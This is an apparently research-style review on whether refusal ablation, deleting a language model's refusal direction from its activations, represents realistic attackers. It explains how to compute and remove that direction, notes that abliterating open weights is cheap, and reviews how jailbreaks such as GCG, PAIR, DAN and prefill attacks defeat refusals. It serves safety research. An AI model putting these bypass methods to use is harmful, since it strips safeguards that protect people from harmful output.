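# Does Removing a Language Model's Refusal Features Simulate a Realistic Attacker?

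## Refusal, its removal, and the attackers it might represent

Refusal ablation switches off a language model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Researchers find the component of the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, delete it while the model runs, and see how the model responds. Some use the deletion to test how firmly a safeguard holds. Others train models with the deletion in force, hoping to make refusal depend on more than one component. Both uses treat the deletion as a stand-in for an attacker, but most people who want to misuse a chat model can only send it text, which gives them no direct control over its internals. How well the deletion represents an attacker depends on which attacker one has in mind and what the test is meant to show.

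### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model begins as a base model, trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Base models refuse some harmful requests and answer many others. Developers turn a base model into a chat model through several more rounds of training, which produce most of the chat model's refusals.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with suitable answers and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define the network, to make those answers more probable. Some of the prompts are toxic and are paired with polite refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a mix with about 5 percent refusal pairs is often enough to get safe replies to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, has a similar share of safety data, with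 roughly 110,000 safety examples out of 2.1 million, based on the counts in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

Preference training usually follows. The developer supplies pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and adjusts the weights to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These stages can have opposite effects on safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 percent of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a collection of prompts that a model ought to decline. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0 percent, preference training raised it, and the finished Instruct model's rate was 3.9 percent.

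Training of this kind teaches a yes-or-no decision about the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from it for GPT-5. The new reward multiplies the answer's safety score by its helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer gets zero however useful it is, and a partial but harmless answer can score higher than a flat refusal. The ablation experiments below test for a switch between refusing and complying, so they are less informative about a model whose safety training rewards many grades of answer in between.

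### The residual stream and the refusal direction

Chat models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. For each token in the conversation the network keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, usually thousands of numbers long. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer then reads it and adds to it twice, once through an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens and once through a small network (an MLP) that works on one token at a time:

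h → h + Attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

h → h + MLP(h)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space. If r is a vector of length 1, the dot product r·h is a single number, and it measures how far the state h extends along r. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a direction for refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the residual stream over each set:

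d = (average h over harmful instructions) − (average h over harmless instructions)

They took these averages at every layer and at each template token between the user's instruction and the model's reply, because at those tokens the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. This gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. Using separate validation prompts, they chose the candidate that best suppressed refusal when removed and best produced it when added, while changing little else. Dividing the chosen vector d by its length gives the refusal direction r.

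The refusal direction is named for its effect when researchers intervene on it, but what it represents is less certain. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", in which case refusal would be a consequence of what the direction represents.

### The two ablation formulas

Arditi and colleagues removed the component along r altogether:

h' = h − r(r·h)

The dot product measures how much of r the state contains, and the subtraction removes that much. This was done at every layer and token position so that no later layer could put the component back.

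Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, reset the component to the value it typically has on harmless requests. If m is the average of r·h over harmless prompts, their version is

h' = h − r(r·h) + m r

They made the change because plain zeroing noticeably damaged performance in their early small-scale trials. They suggest that harmless prompts may not sit near zero along r, in which case zeroing pushes the model into a state unlike any it has been in before. When m is close to zero, the two formulas give nearly the same result.

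A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let r = (1, 0), and suppose a harmful request puts the stream at h = (4, 3). Then r·h = 4, and zeroing this component gives (4, 3) − 4(1, 0) = (0, 3). If harmless requests average 1 along r, resetting the component to that average gives (0, 3) + 1(1, 0) = (1, 3). Both operations leave the second coordinate at 3. This coordinate stands for everything else the model has encoded about the request, such as its topic, which is why an ablated model can still give a relevant answer.

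Reversing the arithmetic induces refusal. If harmful requests average 4 along r, and the two sets differ only along r, then d = (3, 0). Adding d to a harmless request at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 2), which gives it the same component along r as a typical harmful request. This is an example of steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs.

### What ablation did in 2024, and what has changed since

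Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found one working refusal direction in each. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction removed, refusals dropped sharply and an automated classifier flagged many of the answers as unsafe. Adding the direction increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on standard tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where Llama-3 70B's score fell from 61.8 to 59.5.

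Those models are now old, and later work has found that refusal involves more than a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2025) found several independent directions, and cones of directions, that each control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions with a shared core. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, 2026) found that one direction is still enough to control safety refusals, but five are too few to control refusal in general.

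The effect of removing a refusal direction also depends on which prompts are averaged to compute it. Joad and colleagues computed directions from 11 categories of request that a model might decline, including unsafe, unanswerable and incomplete ones. Removing the direction for a single category usually overturned fewer than a quarter of refusals on a pool of prompts drawn from all the categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of the 11 overturned 70 to 87 percent, depending on the model.

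Results on newer models are uneven. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, edited one layer's weights so that they could no longer write along the refusal direction. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5 percent to zero on Olmo 3 7B and from 100 percent to zero on Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 90 to 47.5 percent on Llama-3.1 8B. The smaller drop on Llama may be partly due to editing only one layer, because Wang, Miehling and their co-authors suppressed safety refusals on the same model by removing one direction across the middle third of its layers. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the most effective direction that left the text coherent overturned only 4 percent of refusals. Another overturned 88 percent but made the output incoherent.

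"Ablation" can refer to interventions with different effects. In the same experiments, Reblitz-Richardson deleted the direction from Olmo 3's activations at a single layer during inference, without changing the weights, and refusal rose from 62 to 78 percent. A model that passes an ablation test may therefore have passed only one version of it, and an attacker can try the others.

### Which attackers can perform it

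Ablation requires reading the model's activations to compute r, then changing either the activations or the weights that produce them. Four kinds of access matter for judging who can do this.

| Access | What the attacker controls | Can the attacker ablate? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The prompts sent to an app or programming interface | No |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | The training examples; the provider trains and runs the copy | No |
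| Downloaded weights | The whole model, on the attacker's own machines | Yes |
| Stolen weights | The whole model, if the attacker can get it running | Yes |

An attacker with text-only access can sometimes defeat a safeguard. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1 8B on 572 harmful prompts in 14 languages. The unmodified model complied with 1.9 percent of them in English and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. An attacker could exploit this gap with a translation tool, without knowing anything about residual streams.

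A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service changes the weights, but only through the provider's training procedure. The activations stay on the provider's machines, so the customer can neither compute the refusal direction nor subtract it. A fine-tuning attack might weaken the same component, but experiments would have to confirm that.

Anyone can carry out every step on an open-weight model. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under 5 dollars, with no further training and no examples of harmful answers. The attacker can also write the change permanently into the weights, which is known as abliteration. An attacker who holds the weights can also remove other protections, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's text. On the benchmark HarmBench, Arditi and colleagues' attack success rate against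 Llama-2 7B was 22.6 percent with the default system prompt and 79.9 percent without it. Someone running the model at home can leave the prompt out, so the higher figure applies to this attacker. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (79.2 percent with it and 74.8 percent without it).

Someone who steals a model's weights can do the same things with them as someone who downloads open weights, but the thief is likely to have more resources. Taking a leading developer's model from a guarded data centre and finding the hardware to run it requires a capable, well-funded group, which could afford methods more expensive than ablation.

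The developer also always has the weights, so it can run an ablation test on a closed model that no outsider can edit. Most of the disagreement about whether the test is realistic concerns these closed models.

### Three meanings of "realistic"

The word covers three separate claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

Someone who calls the simulation realistic may mean that an attacker can perform the edit. The table above shows that only attackers with access to the weights can.

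The claim may instead be that a prompt can produce the same internal state. A state is prompt-reachable if some actual text produces it when the unmodified model reads that text. If ablated states are prompt-reachable, then ablation shows what a sufficiently clever attacker could bring about with text alone. The two-dimensional example shows why reachability is hard to judge by eye. After resetting, the request sits at (1, 3). A component of 1 along r is ordinary, since harmless requests average 1, and a second component of 3 is ordinary for a request on this subject, but there may be no text that yields both at once.

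The third claim is that how well a model withstands ablation predicts how well it withstands other attacks. This could be true even if no attacker could perform the edit and no prompt could reproduce the resulting state, as long as ablation and the other attacks exploit the same weakness. It could also be false for an open-weight model that anyone can edit, if prompt attacks on that model succeed in some other way. Testing the claim requires measurements across many models or defences.

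### Worst-case and plausible-case robustness

Each of these claims bears on a different kind of safety assurance. Worst-case robustness is how well a model withstands the strongest attack possible under a stated threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, access and budget. Plausible-case robustness is how well the model withstands the attacks that likely adversaries would use, given their access, skill and budget.

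Yu and colleagues argue that refusal ablation approximates the worst-case perturbation. Which perturbation is worst depends on which attacks are allowed, and they consider vectors added to the residual stream, for instance all those up to a certain length. A model that refused under every such addition would also withstand any prompt whose effect amounted to one of them. But a model that breaks under some added vector is not necessarily vulnerable to prompts, because a text-only attacker may have no way to produce that vector.

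Testers cannot observe the worst case directly, because there may be a stronger attack than any they have tried. Plausible-case testing avoids this problem, but it depends on a forecast of who will attack and how hard they will try.

Suppose a well-known trick prompt obtains harmful answers to 5 percent of requests to a model, a month of automated searching for better prompts obtains 30 percent, and refusal ablation obtains 90 percent. If the weights are public, ablation takes little effort, so the 90 percent figure is relevant to both the worst case and the plausible case. If the model is available only through a text interface, the worst-case figure for text-only attackers is at least 30 percent, and the plausible-case figure for casual misusers is closer to 5 percent. The 90 percent figure is then relevant only if the threat model includes theft of the weights, because ablation requires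 access to them.

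## What successful prompt attacks do to the refusal direction

Refusal ablation would be informative about text-only attackers if their successful prompts had the same effect inside the model. Yu and colleagues (2024 preprint, published in 2025) argue that very different jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's refusals, all work by lowering the request's component along the refusal direction until the model treats the request as harmless. Their method, ReFAT, is based on this claim and trains models to refuse while the refusal direction is missing.

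### Two tests on four attacks

Yu and colleagues used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench to attack three chat models, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, in four ways. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a string of mostly nonsensical tokens that makes a compliant answer more likely when appended to the request. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly in response to the target's replies. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The fourth attack used a fixed set of human-written templates. GCG's search requires the model's weights, but all four attacks produce text that anyone can send.

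For each attack, they kept the requests on which it succeeded and computed the average change in the residual stream at the last token of the user's turn:

s = (average h over the attacked requests) − (average h over the same requests without the attack)

If an attack works like ablation, s should point the opposite way from the refusal direction r. We can measure this with cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For all four attacks and all three models, the similarity between s and −r was well above a chance baseline in every layer but the earliest.

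A cosine similarity well above chance can still leave much of the shift unexplained. In the two-dimensional example above, a harmful request sits at (4, 3) and harmless requests average 1 along r = (1, 0). Suppose a jailbroken version of the request lands at (1, 7). The shift is (−3, 4), which has length 5 and a cosine similarity of 3/5 = 0.6 with −r. In a space of thousands of dimensions, 0.6 would be far above chance, because two random directions have a similarity near zero. But this shift moves the request 4 units at right angles to r and only 3 units along −r. Resetting the component along r to the harmless average would have put the request at (1, 3) instead.

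In the other test, the researchers ran the successful attack prompts again and reset the component along r, this time to its average over the original harmful requests instead of the harmless ones. If that average is 4 in the example, the jailbroken request moves from (1, 7) to (4, 7). The reset sharply reduced the success of all four attacks. This is better evidence than the similarities, because the reset would have done little if the attacks had left the component unchanged. The models also stayed useful with the component held at the harmful average. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, Llama-3 8B's score fell only from 7.24 to 7.07. The small drop is a little surprising, since Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless instructions by adding the same kind of vector, but it suggests that the reset does not simply make a model refuse everything.

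Their evidence that ablation approximates the worst case is weaker. For each request that a model refused, they added 99 random vectors and the refusal direction, all of length 1, and ranked them by how far each moved the model towards compliance. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. But in a space this large, few random vectors will lie near any direction that matters for refusal, so an optimiser could probably find a much more damaging vector.

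### Which suffixes work on other requests

GCG suffixes often work on requests other than the ones they were optimised for. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the properties that make this happen. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models (Qwen2.5 3B, Llama-3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama-2 7B). They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. For each combination they measured how far the suffix pushed the state against the refusal direction:

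push = d·h(request) − d·h(request with suffix)

The direction d is the difference between the model's average internal states on harmful and harmless requests. The researchers also measured how far the suffix moved the state at right angles to d, and how strongly the request activated d without any suffix.

Push was the strongest predictor of success on three of the four models. On the fourth, Vicuna, the request's own activation of d mattered more. With the other measures at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. Movement at right angles had smaller effects, which were positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity of meaning between the two requests predicted little.

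Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues found that push predicted success when they moved suffixes from Llama-3.2 to Qwen. When they moved suffixes from Qwen to Llama-3.2, too few worked to show any effect.

They also changed GCG's objective to reward push. The best setting raised success on Llama-3.2 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent of combinations, but putting the most weight on push cut it to about 1 percent. In a smaller trial, rewarding movement at right angles raised success from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. Push therefore seems to be important to a suffix's success, but optimising too heavily for it sacrifices something else the suffix needs.

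### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness has its own direction, although researchers often assume that the refusal direction also represents it. Steering a model along their harmfulness direction can make it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of the request. According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), Zhao, Huang and colleagues read harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and refusal at the template tokens after it, and found that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without reversing the harmfulness judgement.

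Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used this distinction to compare three attacks. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack disguises it as a coding task. They computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, taking the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction at the template token after it. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1 8B, they found a different pattern for each attack:

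| Prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Below the harmless level | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

On these measurements, refusal ablation has an effect similar to DAN's, reproduces half of CodeAttack's and does not reproduce PAIR's. But the table shows only where the attacked prompts end up along the two directions. Chua and colleagues did not move the prompts back along either direction to see whether the model would then refuse.

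They trained models to activate the two directions together, which should stop an attack that leaves only one of them active. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, PAIR's score against Llama fell from 0.470 to 0.060, while CodeAttack's fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. This fits the table, since CodeAttack leaves neither direction active. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful requests cut PAIR's score to 0.047, so PAIR's fall is weak evidence about the directions.

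They also measured the model's state while it wrote its answers. Under DAN and PAIR, both the harmfulness and the refusal signals returned strongly once the harmful answer was under way, too late to stop it. They returned more weakly under CodeAttack. Arditi and colleagues' ablation removes the refusal component at every token, including those of the answer, so it may suppress a signal that returns under these prompts.

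### Why the two studies disagree about PAIR

Yu and colleagues found that PAIR moves requests against the refusal direction and that restoring the component along it stops the attack. Chua and colleagues found that the refusal direction stays active under PAIR. Part of this conflict may come from naming. Both teams compute a difference of averages, but Chua and colleagues call it "harmfulness" when it is taken at the end of the instruction and "refusal" when it is taken one step later. Yu and colleagues take theirs at the last token of the user's turn. If that is also the last token of the instruction, their refusal direction corresponds to Chua and colleagues' harmfulness direction, and both teams found that PAIR suppresses it.

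The earlier paper *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) shows how loose these labels are. It calls the direction taken at the last instruction token "harmfulness", yet adding that direction to harmless questions makes the model refuse. Small differences in token position can also matter. For a plain harmful question to Vicuna 13B, similarity to this direction was very low at the start of the question and rose rapidly towards the end.

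If Yu and colleagues' direction is really harmfulness, the PAIR results agree but the DAN results conflict. They found that hand-written templates from the same family as DAN also lowered the component along that direction, whereas the other study found that DAN leaves harmfulness active. If the token they used is instead the marker that closes the user's turn, the DAN results agree but the PAIR results conflict. Token position alone therefore cannot reconcile the two studies.

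The choice of layer may explain more. In Llama-3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. In the middle layers, a drop along one is largely a drop along the other, so a team measuring only one of them would see both DAN and PAIR reduce it. Yu and colleagues' restoration acted on both middle and late layers, so it could have repaired a loss along either direction before the two separated. But they also found that the shifts lined up with the reversed refusal direction in late layers, which this does not explain.

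The teams may also have used different standards for "suppressed". Suppose harmful requests average 4 along r, harmless ones average 1, and a PAIR rewrite sits at 3. The rewrite has moved against r, as Yu and colleagues report, but r is still clearly more active than it is for a harmless request, as Chua and colleagues report. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the shift, so it cannot distinguish this drop from a drop to 1.

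Differences in position, layer and baseline could together explain most of the disagreement, but the published measurements don't confirm this. The PAIR prompts may have differed too, since PAIR's output depends on the model that rewrites the prompts, which was Mixtral-8x7B in Yu and colleagues' experiments. The pattern is also unclear on Qwen2.5 7B, the second model that Chua and colleagues studied. They report moderate to high values for PAIR on both directions in one passage of their appendix, but negative harmfulness on both models in another. A direct test would restore each direction separately, at its own token and across layers, on the same set of PAIR prompts.

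Zhao and colleagues found that a model can represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. Low harmfulness can therefore coexist with active refusal, as in the PAIR row of the table, but this does not explain why the model still answers PAIR prompts.

### Attacks that leave the prompt unchanged

A prefill attack supplies the opening words of the model's reply, usually an agreeable phrase, and lets the model continue. The attacker needs the weights or an interface that accepts a partly written reply. Because attention draws only on earlier tokens, nothing in the reply can change the states computed for the prompt. A prefill attack therefore produces no shift at the position where Yu and colleagues measured their shifts.

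Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that the attack still cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 3 percent on Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 100 to 15 percent on Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model. Kwon also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. On the Qwen model, the activations still represented requests as harmful even when the model answered them. The probe's average score was 0.975 for harmful requests that the model answered, 0.966 for those it refused, and 0.055 for harmless prompts.

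The relevant change might still happen later, in the reply. Kwon added the harmfulness direction back at the reply's token positions, which restored refusal in 48 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for a random vector of the same length. In a follow-up, adding it to the first half of the reply had as much effect as adding it throughout, while adding it to the second half had little effect. Adding the full difference between the model's refusing and complying states worked better, restoring refusal on 74 percent of new prompts, while a random vector restored it on none. The harmfulness direction is therefore only part of what changes in the reply.

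Kwon then blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the prefilled words. Refusals rose from 3 to 24 percent, and the share of outputs with harmful content fell from 51 to 18 percent. Blocking the same attention in the base model, which has had no safety training, cut harmful content from 64 to 25 percent. So the attack seems to rely mainly on a language model's general tendency to continue the text it is given. Ablation doesn't strengthen that tendency, so it is a poor simulation of how a prefill attack works, even when both lead to a harmful answer.

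Other attacks that prompt the model to continue a text seem to exploit the same tendency. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, in Llama-2 7B. Removing some heads, which they called "safety heads", made the attack succeed more often, while removing others, called "continuation heads", made it succeed less often. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, amplifying three safety heads cut the attack success rate from 16.0 to 4.4 percent, while amplifying three continuation heads instead raised it to 64.2 percent. A model can therefore comply because its tendency to continue the text has grown stronger, even if nothing has removed its refusal signal.

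### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averages over many prompts can hide differences between individual jailbreaks. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) start from one refused request and one successful jailbreak of it. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations into many directions, or "concepts", that each tend to be active on a recognisable kind of text. Their method copies the value of one concept at one token from the refused version into the jailbreak, choosing the change expected to bring the model's next-word prediction closest to the original refusal. It repeats this until the first word of the model's response matches the first word of the refusal.

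On Llama-3.1 8B this took about six changes on average, and on Gemma-3 27B about nine in the layers where it worked. Each change affects one concept at one token, whereas steering along the refusal direction affects every token of the prompt (50 to 200, according to Kumar and Ahuja), so we can't conclude from these counts that jailbreaks are six or nine times as complicated as refusal ablation. Matching the first word is also only an approximate sign that the whole answer would be a refusal.

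One of their cases does suggest two separate mechanisms. An AutoDAN prompt got Llama to explain how to acquire firearms illegally by stating that it was in "Developer Mode". Llama refused again after two changes at layer 11, which strengthened a concept that responds to harmful requests and weakened one that responds to harmless requests for code. The jailbreak had apparently reduced a sign of harm and added a sign of harmlessness. At layer 3, restoring the refusal took five changes, and the last strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions, which the researchers could not explain.

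### How far the restoration result goes

If an attack needs two changes to succeed, undoing either one will stop it, which limits what we can infer from the restoration experiment. Restoring the component moves a request from (1, 3), where resetting the component would put it, back to (4, 3), and moves a jailbreak from (1, 7) back to (4, 7). The model might refuse in both cases, even though the jailbreak also made a large change that ablation does not make. Restoration therefore shows that the drop along r was necessary for these prompts to work, given everything else they did, but not that it was their only effect. Whether any prompt can produce exactly (1, 3) is a separate, mathematical question.

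Success against four attacks also does not show that every attack needs the drop. Prefill attacks work without changing the prompt's states, and Yu and colleagues did not run the restoration experiment on CodeAttack. Their claim is best supported for GCG, where the restoration result and Ball and colleagues' regressions agree. Even for GCG, the evidence comes from open models with at most 13 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024 or earlier.

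ReFAT's results suggest that GCG can also succeed by means other than lowering the refusal component. If GCG worked only by lowering that component, it should do no better than removing it altogether. On the original Llama-3 8B it did worse, obtaining harmful answers to 27.1 percent of requests against 53.3 percent for ablation. After ReFAT training it did better, with 13.3 percent against 10.4 percent, though the gap is small.

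The failures that Yu and colleagues examined give a clue to what this might be. In one, a GCG suffix containing a few words about Italian led the trained model to apologise in Italian and then supply code for an attack on a web application. In another, the model switched to slangy English and began to explain how to exploit a flaw in server software. The researchers note that such prompts put the model in a linguistic context very different from that of the harmless instructions they had used to compute the refusal direction. They suggest computing it from a wider range of languages and styles.

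Two examples cannot establish that explanation, but it fits Joad and colleagues' finding that the effect of removing a refusal direction depends on the prompts used to compute it. A model might pass an ablation test based on standard English requests and still answer the same requests when a prompt shifts it into another language or register.

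## Whether any prompt can produce an ablated internal state

Even if successful jailbreaks lower the refusal component, there may be no prompt that puts an unmodified model in exactly the state that ablation creates. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that almost certainly no prompt exactly reproduces the state that steering creates. But their proof concerns exact equality between vectors, and a text-only attacker only needs a prompt that brings the model close enough to that state to give the same answer.

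### Why two prompts almost never share a state

A model reads at most K tokens, each from a vocabulary V of fixed size, so the number of possible prompts is finite:

|V| + |V|² + … + |V|^K

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹¹ different prompts of 100 tokens. But each prompt produces only one state at its last token in a given layer, and a finite number of states cannot fill a continuous space, so an edited state can easily be one that none of these prompts produces.

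The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, in which Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) show that two different prompts almost never produce the same state. They treat the state as a function of the model's weights, θ, and prove that this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near any point. Addition, multiplication, exponentials and smooth activation functions all have this property, and chaining them together preserves it.

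For two prompts s and s', consider the squared distance between their states:

g(θ) = ‖h(s; θ) − h(s'; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. So if one choice of weights gives the two prompts different internal states, almost all choices do. If the prompts end in different tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a choice by switching off the layers and giving those tokens different starting vectors. If the prompts differ only earlier, the researchers set one attention head to copy information from the first mismatch to the end.

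Developers initialise weights at random, so the weights have zero probability of starting in a set of measure zero. Training preserves this because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but does not flatten it into a set of measure zero. "Almost surely" in these theorems refers to the random initialisation, so the result covers nearly every model someone could train this way.

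Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models, counting any distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last.

The theorem assumes numbers of unlimited precision, but computers round. Suppose a state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in all. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some prompts must produce the same state. In practice such collisions seem to be rare. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found none on sampled prompts in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a small number with 4 bits.

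### From distinct prompts to unreachable states

Mishra and colleagues replace one of the two natural states with a steered one. Steering adds a vector v at every token position. If h̃(s; θ) is the state for prompt s after the additions at earlier positions, the distance to the natural state of another prompt s' is

g(θ, v) = ‖h(s'; θ) − (h̃(s; θ) + v)‖²

If g is zero, the prompt s' reproduces the steered state exactly. This has probability zero when the weights and v are both drawn at random. The proof uses the case v = 0, where g is the distance between the states of two ordinary prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues have shown that this distance is not always zero.

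Researchers usually compute steering vectors from the model's own states rather than drawing them at random. Arditi and colleagues, for example, used the difference between the model's average states on harmful and harmless prompts. Such a vector depends on the weights θ, but averages and differences of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so the same method works as long as some choice of weights rules out a match. Mishra and colleagues construct such weights for any pair of prompts, given at least two harmful and two harmless prompts and some conditions on how those prompts vary.

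One of these conditions is that no token appears at the same position in every prompt in a set. Chat-formatted prompts violate it because they share template tokens, and the refusal direction is usually extracted from those tokens. The problem looks fixable, because where the paper works through the algebra in full, it only needs to exclude sets in which all the harmful prompts end in one token and all the harmless prompts end in another.

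Someone could also force a match by setting v to the difference between the two states. Mishra and colleagues prove that this match almost surely breaks at the next token, so the sequence of states as a whole does not stay natural.

### Extending the argument to ablation

These theorems cover adding a fixed vector, and the paper's refusal experiments subtract one. Ablation instead removes an amount that depends on the state. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where d = (3, 0), subtracting d and resetting the component both move an average harmful request to (1, 3). For a harmful request at (5, 3), subtracting d gives (2, 3), but resetting the component still gives (1, 3).

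The argument carries over, and it becomes simpler. After zeroing, every ablated state satisfies r·h' = 0. A natural prompt s' can match one of these states only if its own component along r is exactly zero. Since r points the same way as d, this requires

f(θ) = d(θ)·h(s'; θ) = 0

This function is a sum of products of real-analytic functions, so it is real-analytic too. We now need only one choice of weights for which it isn't zero. One example is a network that only averages the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, with every embedding a multiple of the same vector. Both d and h(s') then lie along that vector, and for almost any choice of multiples neither is zero, as long as some token appears with different frequency in the harmful and harmless sets. So almost surely no prompt has a component of exactly zero along d, and no prompt reproduces a zeroed state.

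Much the same argument applies when ablation resets the component to its harmless average, m. A prompt s' would then have to satisfy r·h(s') = m, and if the harmless prompts are varied, almost surely no prompt's component equals their average exactly. Ablating at more layers or positions doesn't change this, because the requirement applies only to the natural state that would have to match the ablated one.

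This version also shows how little the result rules out. Suppose a harmless request produces an internal state with a component of 1.0001, and resetting changes that component to 1. Almost surely, no prompt produces the new state, but the model will give the same answer as before.

### What exact unreachability leaves open

The same weakness affects the original theorems, which set no minimum size for the steering vector. Even if a vector is shrunk to a billionth of its length, the steered state almost surely has no matching prompt. But the output would normally be identical to the unsteered model's, so the original prompt already reproduces the behaviour.

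A model's output probabilities change continuously with its internal state. If the model always picks the most probable next token, a small enough change in the state leaves its choice the same, unless two tokens are exactly tied for most probable. Each ablated state is therefore surrounded by a region of states that give the same answer. An attacker could get that answer with a prompt that produces any state in the region, if such a prompt exists.

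One can picture the natural states as separate dots on a sheet of paper, with the ablated state in the blank space between them:

| Point on the sheet | Position | Does a prompt produce it? | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (4, 3) | Yes | Refusal |
| Ablated harmful request | (1, 3) | No | Harmful answer |
| Rewritten harmful request | (1.01, 3.02) | Yes | The same harmful answer |

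The last row is hypothetical. If such a prompt exists, an attacker can use text to exploit the weakness that ablation revealed, even though no prompt reaches (1, 3) itself. If the nearest natural state that still represents the request is far away and leads to a refusal, an attacker may never be able to exploit that weakness with text. The theorems are consistent with both cases, and Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work.

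They correctly conclude that success with steering does not by itself imply a vulnerability to prompts. But they also state that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, which goes beyond what they prove. In one of their own tests, they put the steered model's harmful answer into a prompt and told Llama-3.2 1B to copy it. The model copied it word for word, while its activations stayed different from the steered ones. This is useless as an attack, since the prompt already contains the answer, but it shows that different internal states can lead to the same output.

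### The search for a matching prompt

The experiments in the same paper give some evidence about approximate closeness. Mishra and colleagues used three small models released in 2024 and early 2025 (Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B). They tested two steering vectors on ten prompts each. One vector removed refusal, and the other gave the model an "evil" persona.

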